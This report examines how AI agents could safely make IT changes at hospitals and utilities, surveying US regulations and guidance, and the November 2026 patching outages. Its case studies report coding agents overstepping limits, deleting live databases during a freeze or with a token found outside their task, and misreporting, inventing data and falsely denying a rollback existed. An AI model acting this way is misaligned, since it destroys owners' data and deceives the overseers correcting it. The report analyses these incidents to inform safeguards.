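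The benefit of a freeze disappears if waiting is itself dangerous. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA on 30 November, urges organisations to install security updates promptly because attackers now use AI agents to work faster and against more targets. If an organisation cannot install an update at once, CISA suggests removing the system or adding other protection. These alternatives can still conflict with a freeze, since blocking a vulnerable service at the firewall is also a change.

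A short freeze around a known peak therefore seems reasonable for a system that nobody can fully test. A month-long blanket freeze is much harder to defend, especially if getting an exception takes a week.

### The rules for the North American grid

Some change control is compulsory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards for the continent's main power grid, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce them. CIP-010, the standard that applies most directly to an agent's changes, covers computer systems whose loss could have a medium or high impact on the main grid, so it leaves out much of the local network that delivers power to homes.

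NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024) is the final draft of the next version and marks every change from the current one. The current version requires a utility to keep a baseline record of its systems' operating system, software, open network ports and security updates. The utility must authorise any change to this baseline, work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect, check afterwards that they still work, and update the record within 30 days. Before installing software, it must verify the software's source and that nobody has altered it, if the supplier provides a way to do so.

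For systems in the highest category, the utility must also test the change first. If it cannot use a separate test system, it may test on the live one in a way that minimises harm. If it does use a test system, it must record the differences between the two systems and how it allowed for them.

FERC approved the new version on 19 March 2026, and it becomes mandatory in 2028. Utilities can adopt it early, at six, twelve or eighteen months after FERC's order took effect. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the effective date as 26 May, so the first utilities could have switched in late November.

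The new version drops the compulsory baseline and instead requires utilities to authorise any change that alters how a security control behaves. Baselines suit machines that stay the same for months, but many systems now run on virtual machines, which exist only as software and can be created and deleted automatically within minutes. NERC will accept change records "authorizing systems to automate changes" as evidence of authorisation. The new version doesn't mention AI agents, but a utility could plausibly use that wording to authorise an agent once and let it make many changes. The utility would still have to verify after each change that the security controls worked, though it could use automatically generated records as proof.

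CIP-010 is a security standard, which limits how much it protects the service. An agent that restarts the display in a control room during a heatwave alters no security control, so this part of the standard would not require anyone to authorise the restart, even though the operators would lose their view of the grid. A utility that wants to prevent this has to use its own change control.

### The rules for American hospitals

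The closest US equivalent for hospitals is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the health-privacy law. It requires hospitals to plan for emergencies that damage systems holding patients' electronic records. The University at Buffalo's *Contingency Plan Policy (UBIT HIPAA)* restates the legal text, which lists "system failure" with fire and natural disaster among those emergencies. A hospital should therefore already have a plan for a server failure, including one caused by an agent.

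The health department's summary, HHS (2018), lists three plans that a hospital needs: one for regular backups, one for restoring lost data, and one for keeping critical functions going during an emergency so that patients' data stay protected. UConn's *Business Continuity Disaster Recovery* (2024), a university policy based on the same rule, describes the backups as "retrievable exact copies" of the data. The rule also covers testing the plans and ranking applications by how critical they are. That ranking would be one of the most useful documents a hospital could give an agent.

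These duties cover what happens after a failure, not when a hospital should allow a change or who should approve it. Even an exact copy does not guarantee that an agent can undo a deletion, because the copy lacks any data that arrived after the backup ran.

The government has proposed a large revision of the HIPAA Security Rule but postponed the final version from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). Until then, the existing rule applies.

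### The December 2025 guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most detailed official advice on AI in industrial systems. CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary.

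The agencies set out four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it fails and how staff can lose manual skills by relying on it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job, since an established tool may do the same work with less risk.
3. Establish governance, which covers responsibilities, testing and audits.
4. Build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because a model can produce false information that looks plausible. By safety they mean physical safety, so a language model should not decide whether a chlorine reading is high enough to stop a pump. They expect language models to be used mostly on business networks, perhaps with data copied from the industrial side. They expect predictive models closer to the machinery, such as one trained on sensor readings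 to predict when a generator is likely to fail.

Maintenance doesn't fit neatly into this division. An agent that updates the server displaying a reservoir's level isn't making a safety decision as the agencies use the term, but if the update fails, the operators lose the screen they use to make such decisions.

CISA and its partners distinguish AI that recommends actions from AI that takes them. Operators can put recommendations through their existing change control, where a person assesses them. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Where AI rewrites control logic, they suggest building in points where a person steps in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a second sensor's.

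To the agencies, fail-safe operation means that a plant can fall back on conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they switch, and write down how to bypass it. However, plants may not be able to sustain manual control for long. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security...*.

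Switching off can also be the wrong way for a maintenance agent to fail. If someone stops the agent after it removes the old forwarding program but before it installs the new one, result forwarding stays down. A safe stop has to finish or reverse the current step, and the operator needs to work out which before the job starts.

The agencies' preference for one-way data flow restricts AI agents more than any other part of the guidance. They recommend pushing data from the industrial network to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the network and nobody can use it as a route in. An agent that receives data this way can study a copy of the pump readings and diagnose a fault, but it has no write access, so a person must make the repair. The agencies say "prefer", which leaves room for other designs. Even with a one-way link, an engineer who gets used to typing in whatever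 the agent recommends no longer provides much oversight.

### Later guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, six of the nine agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It covers agents in ordinary IT systems, such as the results server, and refers readers with industrial systems to the December document. Both documents are guidance and create no new legal duties.

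Its main recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to critical systems. By that standard, it's hard to justify letting agents carry out some of Stanford Health Care's firewall changes. The agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, so they know that practice already departs from their advice.

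Where agents do act, the agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. They recommend requiring approval for actions such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Operators should classify an agent's actions by likely impact, probability and reversibility, and should set agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime switches off security updates to avoid restarts; anyone who measured only outages would think it was being cautious.

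The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend that operators hold every request to delete logs until a person approves it. This is meant to stop a dishonest employee from getting a patching agent to clear the firewall logs while it works. But if the hospital applied the rule literally, the results server's disk could keep filling up at two in the morning because the agent could not delete expired logs without approval. The hospital could avoid both problems by having an ordinary scheduled program delete expired logs, or by letting the agent move them to another disk.

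In October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices cover preparation, detection, recovery and reporting.

### What an agent can follow as written

Some of these norms can be written directly as instructions or software. Others depend on people working at human speed, or on knowledge that nobody has written down.

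| Norm | Can an agent follow it as written? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Make no change until a named person approves it | Yes, if software enforces the block | Whether the approver had time to read the request |
| Verify where software came from and that nobody has altered it | Yes | A genuine update can be faulty, as CrowdStrike's file was |
| Check security controls after a change | Yes | Whether the service still works |
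| Observe a freeze | Yes, if it has dates and a list of systems | Whether an urgent repair deserves an exception |
| Use agents only for low-risk tasks | Only if somebody has rated the tasks correctly | Optus's register listed the firewall as low risk |
| Stop and ask when uncertain | In part | The agent may be confident and wrong, or nobody may be awake |
| Assess the impact of a change | In part | Anything that staff know and have not recorded |

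Maintenance windows are implicitly designed for human speed. In an hour, an engineer might make three changes and watch the effect of each, whereas an agent could make three hundred. A window for an agent therefore needs a limit on the number of changes and a pause after each one long enough for problems to appear. Emergency change procedures have the same weakness, because approving changes afterwards works only if there are few emergencies to review.

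Approval by a colleague also stops working at high volume. If agents submit 200 requests a day and each takes ten minutes to read properly, reviewers need more than 33 hours every day. Either they will start to skim, or the organisation will have to turn the most common requests into standard changes with firm limits.

An agent's speed can also help. On a network like Optus's, an agent could place a test emergency call within a minute of every change and reverse the change if the call failed, provided the procedure required this and the agent had a safe way to make the call. People tend to skip such checks after the first fifteen upgrades have gone well.

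Tacit knowledge is harder to give an agent. The laboratory manager knew about the blood bank because she worked there, but an agent relying on the incorrect diagram would have missed it, however fast it worked. The hospital can record who owns each system, which services depend on it and when it is busiest, and have the agent compare that record with the server's actual traffic. If the traffic includes messages from a machine that is not in the record, the impact assessment is unfinished and the agent should ask the laboratory before continuing.

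## Two agents that deleted live databases

Coding agents deleted the live databases of two small businesses, one in July 2025 and the other in April 2026. Nobody's life depended on either database, and both owners eventually got their data back. But the owners and their suppliers published enough detail to follow both incidents almost step by step, and most of the weaknesses they describe could also exist in a hospital.

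### A freeze that existed only in writing

Replit sells a service that builds and runs apps from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, spent more than a week testing Replit's agent, posting about it as he went. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin complained that before the deletion the agent had covered up bugs with invented data and written a report falsely stating that almost everything worked.

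Lemkin declared a "code and action freeze". According to Analytics India Magazine, the project's standing instructions file barred the agent from making more changes without explicit permission and required it to show him every proposed change first.

On the ninth day, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. In messages that he posted as screenshots, the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had then run "npm run db:push" without asking. In projects like this one, a command with that name usually changes a database's tables to match a description in the code, and it can delete tables that the description leaves out. Fortune reported that the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

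Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data, but the account of the order of events comes from the agent's messages. An earlier step may have emptied the database before the command ran, or a query may have failed or been run in the wrong place, in which case the records were still there until the agent tried to fix the problem.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back and that there were no automatic backups. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. He later said that the data was real but the app was only a demonstration, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. In a hospital, staff who believed a false report like this might spend the night retyping results that they could have restored in minutes.

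Nothing enforced Lemkin's freeze, so the agent could still write to the database. Replit also used the same database for previews, testing and the live app. Masad promised separate databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. That mode would have enforced the freeze by preventing the agent from running commands.

Replit now keeps the development and live databases separate, according to its documentation. However, when a user publishes an app, Replit compares the structure of the two databases and automatically applies the differences to the live one. If an agent removed a table during development, publishing the app might therefore delete that table from the live database too, unless a person or an automated check caught the change first.

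### The nine-second deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the software for testing changes, when it found login details that did not match.

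The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes.

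The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, which turned out to hold the live database. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, which took nine seconds by Crane's account. Railway kept each volume's backups with the volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

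Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* describes this as an outage of more than 30 hours, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers could use the software again, with three months of bookings missing. For a car-rental desk, a system with missing records is better than no system. In a hospital it could be worse, because a doctor looking at a three-month-old allergy list may not realise that anything is missing, and so may not check another way as they would if they knew the system was down.

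Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, reports that the company had kept "disaster backups" at another site. Railway could therefore reverse the deletion, but for three days PocketOS could not reverse it or tell whether anyone else could.

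Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but he conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. Such a limit might not have helped, because it restricts where an agent can act but not what it can do there. PocketOS's web addresses presumably belonged to its live service, so a token that could manage them might still have been able to delete the live database. PocketOS needed a token that could only change web addresses.

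Railway already knew about the missing delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer wrote on its support forum that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that customers had 48 hours to cancel deletions made through the website, but that requests sent directly by software took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to software requests and to backups.

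### Confessions are generated text

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, starting with one against guessing. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked". Many news reports led with these statements, and PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) inferred that the PocketOS agent had knowingly broken its guidelines.

The text doesn't support that. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such statements from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far, and that agents sometimes try to please the user. By the time Crane asked, the conversation contained both the rules and the deletion, so the agent could have written a convincing confession whatever the cause. Lemkin's question, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, supplied the answer. He asked whether the agent had deleted the whole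 database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed.

Some of what an agent writes afterwards is still useful because people can check it. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, so the quoted rule did not mention databases or hosting companies. A sensible engineer would have seen that the same principle applied. The agent made that connection in its text after the deletion, but this is not evidence that the model considered the rule before it.

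An investigator would learn more from the command log, the files the agent opened before it found the token, and its exact instructions than from the agent's own explanation, though the explanation can suggest where to look. The agent's statements about what can be recovered need checking before anyone relies on them, because Replit's agent was wrong about that.

### What would have stopped each step

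Both incidents needed several things to go wrong in a row, and most of them had a fairly ordinary remedy.

| Incident | Step | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could still make changes during the freeze | Read-only access until the freeze ended |
| Replit | The database appeared empty | An agent that reported this and asked, or checked with a second query |
| Replit | The agent worked directly on live data | A separate database for development |
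| Replit | The agent ran the command | Software that held the command until Lemkin approved it |
| Replit | The agent ruled out a rollback | A person who checked the documentation or tried the rollback |
| PocketOS | The login details did not match | An agent that reported the mismatch and asked |
| PocketOS | The agent found a token in an unrelated file | Keeping live tokens off the computer where the agent worked |
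| PocketOS | The token allowed deletions | A narrower token, for web addresses only |
| PocketOS | The volume held live data | An agent that looked up which service used the volume |
| PocketOS | The deletion took effect at once | A 48-hour delay |
| PocketOS | The backups went with the volume | Separate backups that PocketOS could restore itself |

Asking first would have prevented both deletions, but neither agent did so, even though both had written instructions that favored it. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the company receiving a destructive request should require a confirmation the agent cannot complete itself, such as a reply to a text message. He is right about deletions on this scale. He also accepted some of the blame, telling a critic that his company's mistake was keeping a live key on its computer.

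Delayed deletion would have made the biggest difference at PocketOS and probably none at Replit. Railway's delay applies to a whole volume, while the command at Replit changed tables inside a database, so Lemkin needed a recent copy of the data. A delay also protects data better than it protects the service. If an agent deletes the disk under a hospital's results server, the wards may lose access to results immediately, even if an engineer can later restore the disk with one click.

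### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In a third case, Amazon denies that its AI was to blame. The Financial Times reported that in mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use to examine their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

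Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The company attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and wrote that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

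These accounts conflict less than the tone of the rebuttal suggests. Amazon called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, which is not a denial that Kiro made the change. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why the agent chose it. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment too, though most engineers would probably have tried something less drastic first. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but the newspaper's report includes no figures to support that.

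Employees said that the engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but did not in this case because the company treated the agent as an extension of the engineer using it. Besides correcting the role to restrict who could take such an action, Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

The two sides also disagree about whether this happened twice. Employees described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. A second disruption apparently did occur, but outsiders know almost nothing about it.

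### No known case at a hospital or utility

As of early October 2026, there seemed to be no public case of an AI agent disrupting a hospital or a utility while doing administrative work. The health care incidents Bettelheim lists concern privacy and unauthorised access. In one, a transcription agent joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario and emailed a summary with patients' details to 65 people. The nearest case in a national health system is an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, but *OpenAI's Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions* (Robinson, 2026) reports no interruption to services.

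This is weak evidence that it has not happened. Hospitals have had few places to report such a failure. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A hospital that traced a two-hour outage to a bad restart might also record it as a server fault without noting that an agent had issued the command. Utility regulators are just starting to examine the use of AI. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* that New York's regulator had audited AI use by the state's utilities and warned of a "growing dependency".

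It's also possible that there have been very few cases or none. Few hospitals appear to let agents change their IT systems, and those that do may start with harmless jobs and supervise them closely.

### How far the software cases carry over

Hospitals and utilities have the same technical weaknesses, such as passwords in forgotten files, accounts with more access than their owners realise, and backups that nobody has tried to restore. Some of their software runs on the same cloud services that start-ups use. An agent that mistakes a live disk of car bookings for a test disk would make the same mistake with a disk of blood results.

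These cases are a much weaker guide to the likelihood of a similar failure at a hospital or power company. Lemkin was experimenting on his own, and PocketOS is a small company. As far as anyone has reported, neither had a change advisory board or a second engineer who had to approve the agent's command. A large hospital usually has both, and a power company also has legal duties. But Amazon's normal approval step did not apply to the agent, even though the company's operations staff are among the most experienced in the world.

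Hospitals may also find it harder to add safeguards after an incident. Replit and Railway could change their products for every customer within days or weeks because they ran the software themselves. A hospital may depend on a laboratory system that its supplier updates twice a year, with no delayed deletion and no way to limit an account to one type of action. The hospital would then have to add the safeguard outside the system, for example by routing all the agent's requests through a program that refuses deletions.

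PocketOS's customers could rebuild bookings from payment records, and a late booking was mostly an inconvenience. A laboratory can resend results too, but most are needed in far less than three days. The software cases therefore probably overstate how often an agent would get as far as deleting a hospital's database and greatly understate the harm this would do.

The models have also changed. Replit was apparently using Claude 4 Sonnet, and newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's best. Newer models may be more careful, but the file deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are a reason not to assume so.

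### Why the reports give no rate

Similar accidents have been reported since the Replit case, though these reports don't show how common they are. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a site that runs courses, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. Later that year, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished television season.

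An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the number of jobs in which one could have happened, and neither figure is public. Suppose the press has reported 20 deletions. If those are a tenth of the real total, and agents have done 10 million jobs with the power to delete live data, the rate is one in 50,000. If they are a thousandth of the total, and agents have done a million such jobs, the rate is one in 50. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the public record rules out either set of assumptions, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of a thousand.

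Which accidents become public depends heavily on chance. PocketOS became famous because its founder wrote a gripping post that included a confession. The Kiro dispute became public because employees talked to a newspaper about an interruption that, according to Amazon, no customer had asked about. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April, apparently by hand, got a single reply on a support forum. Anyone who compared agents with people by counting news stories would include the agent's deletion on Railway but miss this customer's.

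Public databases of AI incidents have the same gaps because they rely largely on the press. The AI Incident Database's record of the PocketOS deletion is based on one PC Gamer article. The AI Incident Database (2026) dated a near miss with a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital by the magazine report, because the only date given for the event was "a few years" earlier. A chart of incidents by year would therefore put it in the wrong year.

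The OECD's monitor of AI incidents uses AI to write its summaries, and some contain errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin got his data back. It also describes the invented data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, although he had complained about invented data before the deletion. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists a supplier of car-rental software under real estate. Readers can use such entries to find cases, but should check the facts against accounts from the people involved.

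A hospital can work out how often its own agents issue harmful commands more easily than anyone can for the industry. It can count the jobs in which an agent had write access and the harmful commands that a person or a permission blocked. The blocked commands matter most at first, because a hospital with a few hundred agent jobs a month could go years without a serious accident even if an agent regularly tried to delete the wrong folder.

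## The November 2026 outages and the cost of waiting

In the United States in mid-November 2026, air traffic control, several banks and a spy agency all had outages within a week. Some officials blamed hurried patching, and a public argument began over how quickly to install security updates. A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw, in these cases usually one that an attacker could use.

### The banks and the NSA

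On Monday 16 November, customers of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble for hours with online banking and payments. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and US Bank reported delays on transactions involving Chase, according to *Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Chase blamed a software bug in hardware at its own sites. An FBI official traced the outage to a software release the bank had rolled out earlier that day.

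The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, lost the use of a network for classified information at about the same time. It attributed the outage to "scheduled routine maintenance", as quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026).

Neither explanation mentioned AI. The Washington Sun reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the outages. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through "a lot of patches all at once". The Sun relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that her publication had not confirmed the story.

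Two later statements carry more weight because their sources are named. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the office of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had linked botched patches to both the NSA and the bank outages. Then Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the recent banking glitches on security patching in real time in response to AI (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). His bank had disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

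The public and private explanations are compatible. A patch is a software release, and staff often install patches during scheduled maintenance. Hurried patching therefore likely contributed to at least some of the bank outages. The case is weaker for the NSA, since Warner's office may have been repeating the briefing that the Sun's sources described.

Nobody has publicly identified a specific patch, the flaw it fixed or how it failed. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything" (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated attack.

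There is also no public evidence that an AI agent installed any of the patches. AI found the flaws, and people seem to have done the rest with their usual tools. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, goes well beyond this. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin also told Fox News that he believed AI was responsible, but his source was an industry contact he would not name.

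### The air traffic ground stop

The best-known outage of that week had a different cause. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures until 8:15 p.m. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days and affected more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers.

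Some people suspected SMART, an $875 million AI system that the FAA had just introduced, of causing the outage. The agency denied any link (Associated Press, *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said on the evening of the outage that SMART only gives controllers recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that process radar data for controllers' screens (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

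Duffy's reason is sound but incomplete, because a purely advisory program could in principle still overload a network it shares with other systems. The investigators' later findings are better evidence. They traced the excess traffic to two possible sources, a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilized once the contractor blocked traffic from both. At El Dorado, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router as part of a move from copper wire to fibre.

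Since then, everyone involved has given a slightly different account.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and the move to fibre made this worse, so messages flooded the network |
| Bryan Bedford, head of the FAA, 1 December | A "bad installation". The new router could not configure itself because of a fault in the main fibre line |
| Duffy, 2 December | A configuration error, and inadequate monitoring by L3Harris. The FAA's own monitoring also needed to improve |
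| Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the manufacturer | The device worked as configured |

Bedford's version comes from ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), and Duffy's from Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. The accounts mostly agree that the trouble involved the new equipment in Arkansas. They disagree about who was at fault, which is unsurprising because the parties might have to pay for it. Bedford called his finding preliminary.

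None of the public accounts mentions a security patch, so the ground stop is not evidence about hurried patching, but it is relevant to the timing of other changes. At the Senate hearing, Jacky Rosen, a senator and former software developer, asked who would change a live system at "the busiest peak time, a Friday afternoon" (Raw Story, *Duffy buried by Dem over shutdown*, 2026). Part of the answer is that the contractor set off the failure while trying to solve a network problem, as Bedford told the House (Chappell, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). An agent would have had to ask whether that problem could wait until the early hours of Saturday, and the answer isn't clear from the public accounts.

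### Open holes and broken services

People who want faster patching and people who want more testing are both describing real dangers. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then look for anyone who has not installed it. AI has made this quicker and has also greatly increased the number of patches. Stanciuc noted that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

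Yuval Itzchakov, the chief technology officer of a security company, told Reuters about the other danger (*Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say*, The Straits Times, 2026). He said emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that engineers don't always have time to test every update, but he thinks the disruption is worth it. He compared it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is a nuisance but much better than a collapse.

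The comparison is helpful, but it leaves out that the repair crew could bring down the bridge. Patching is better only if it removes more danger than it adds, and that differs from one flaw to the next.

Attackers never seem to exploit most software flaws. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026 by mid-November. Attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. An organisation whose software contained 2,000 typical flaws from that list would expect attackers to have exploited about 27 of them somewhere. If its engineers could identify those 27, they could patch them immediately and test the patches for the rest properly.

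The 1.4% figure covers the whole world, so an agent shouldn't treat it as the chance that its own server will be attacked. A particular hospital's risk from a particular flaw is usually much lower, but it can be higher, for example when attackers are already using the flaw and the server faces the internet. The count also misses unnoticed attacks, and attackers have had little time to use flaws disclosed last week. Sorting fixes is also harder in practice because suppliers often bundle them, so a hospital that wants one urgent repair may have to accept a hundred others.

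### Comparing the choices

An agent with a patch to install has at least four choices. It can act now, test first, act now with a rollback ready, or ask someone. The sensible rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm, which means multiplying the chance of each bad outcome by its size and adding up the results. The comparison needs these quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the patch breaks the service, and *p*′ is the lower chance that remains after a test.
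- *L* is how long the service stays down if the patch breaks it and nobody has prepared a rollback.
- *r* is how long it stays down if a rollback is ready.
- *a* is the chance, for each day without the patch, that an attacker uses the flaw to take the service down.
- *A* is how long the service stays down after such an attack.
- *d* is the number of days spent testing, and *w* is the number of days spent waiting for an answer.

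Acting now has an expected loss of *pL*. Testing first changes this to *p*′*L* + *adA*, because the test makes the patch safer, which lowers *p* to *p*′, but leaves the server exposed while it runs, which adds *adA*. Acting with a rollback ready has an expected loss of *pr*. Asking a person has an expected loss of *awA* plus the expected loss of whatever the person decides.

These numbers are invented to illustrate the method. Suppose the patch has a 2% chance of causing a six-hour outage. A day of testing would cut that chance to 0.5% but add a 0.1% chance of an attack that takes the service down for ten days (240 hours). With a rollback ready, engineers could end an outage caused by the patch in 20 minutes. Someone who can approve the patch will answer within an hour.

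| Choice | Calculation | Expected outage |
|---|---|---|
| Patch now, no rollback | 2% × 6 hours | 0.12 hours |
| Test for a day, then patch | (0.5% × 6 hours) + (0.1% × 240 hours) | 0.27 hours |
| Patch now, rollback ready | 2% × ⅓ hour | 0.007 hours |
| Ask, then patch with a rollback ready | (0.1% × 1/24 × 240 hours) + 0.007 hours | 0.017 hours |

Testing more than doubles the expected outage here, even though it looks like the cautious choice. It reduces the harm from a bad patch from 0.12 hours to 0.03 hours, but the extra day of exposure adds 0.24 hours.

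The ranking changes if attacks are less likely. With a daily attack chance of 0.01%, testing first has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.024 = 0.054 hours, less than half that of patching at once without a rollback. The expected losses are equal when the daily chance is 0.0375%, or about one in 2,700. Testing first may therefore be reasonable for an agent responsible for an internal server that no outsider can reach, but perhaps not for one responsible for a public website.

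Preparing a rollback is still the best choice at either attack rate. Testing the patch as well would be better only if the daily chance of an attack were below about one in 48,000, because the rollback already limits the harm from a bad patch and testing would prevent little additional harm.

The one-day test length is also arbitrary. If an hour's test caught half of the bad patches, the loss would be 0.06 hours from the remaining failures and 0.01 from the exposure. The total of 0.07 is lower than for either patching immediately without a rollback or testing for a day, even at the higher attack rate. People who argue about whether to patch tonight or next week often overlook the option of a short test.

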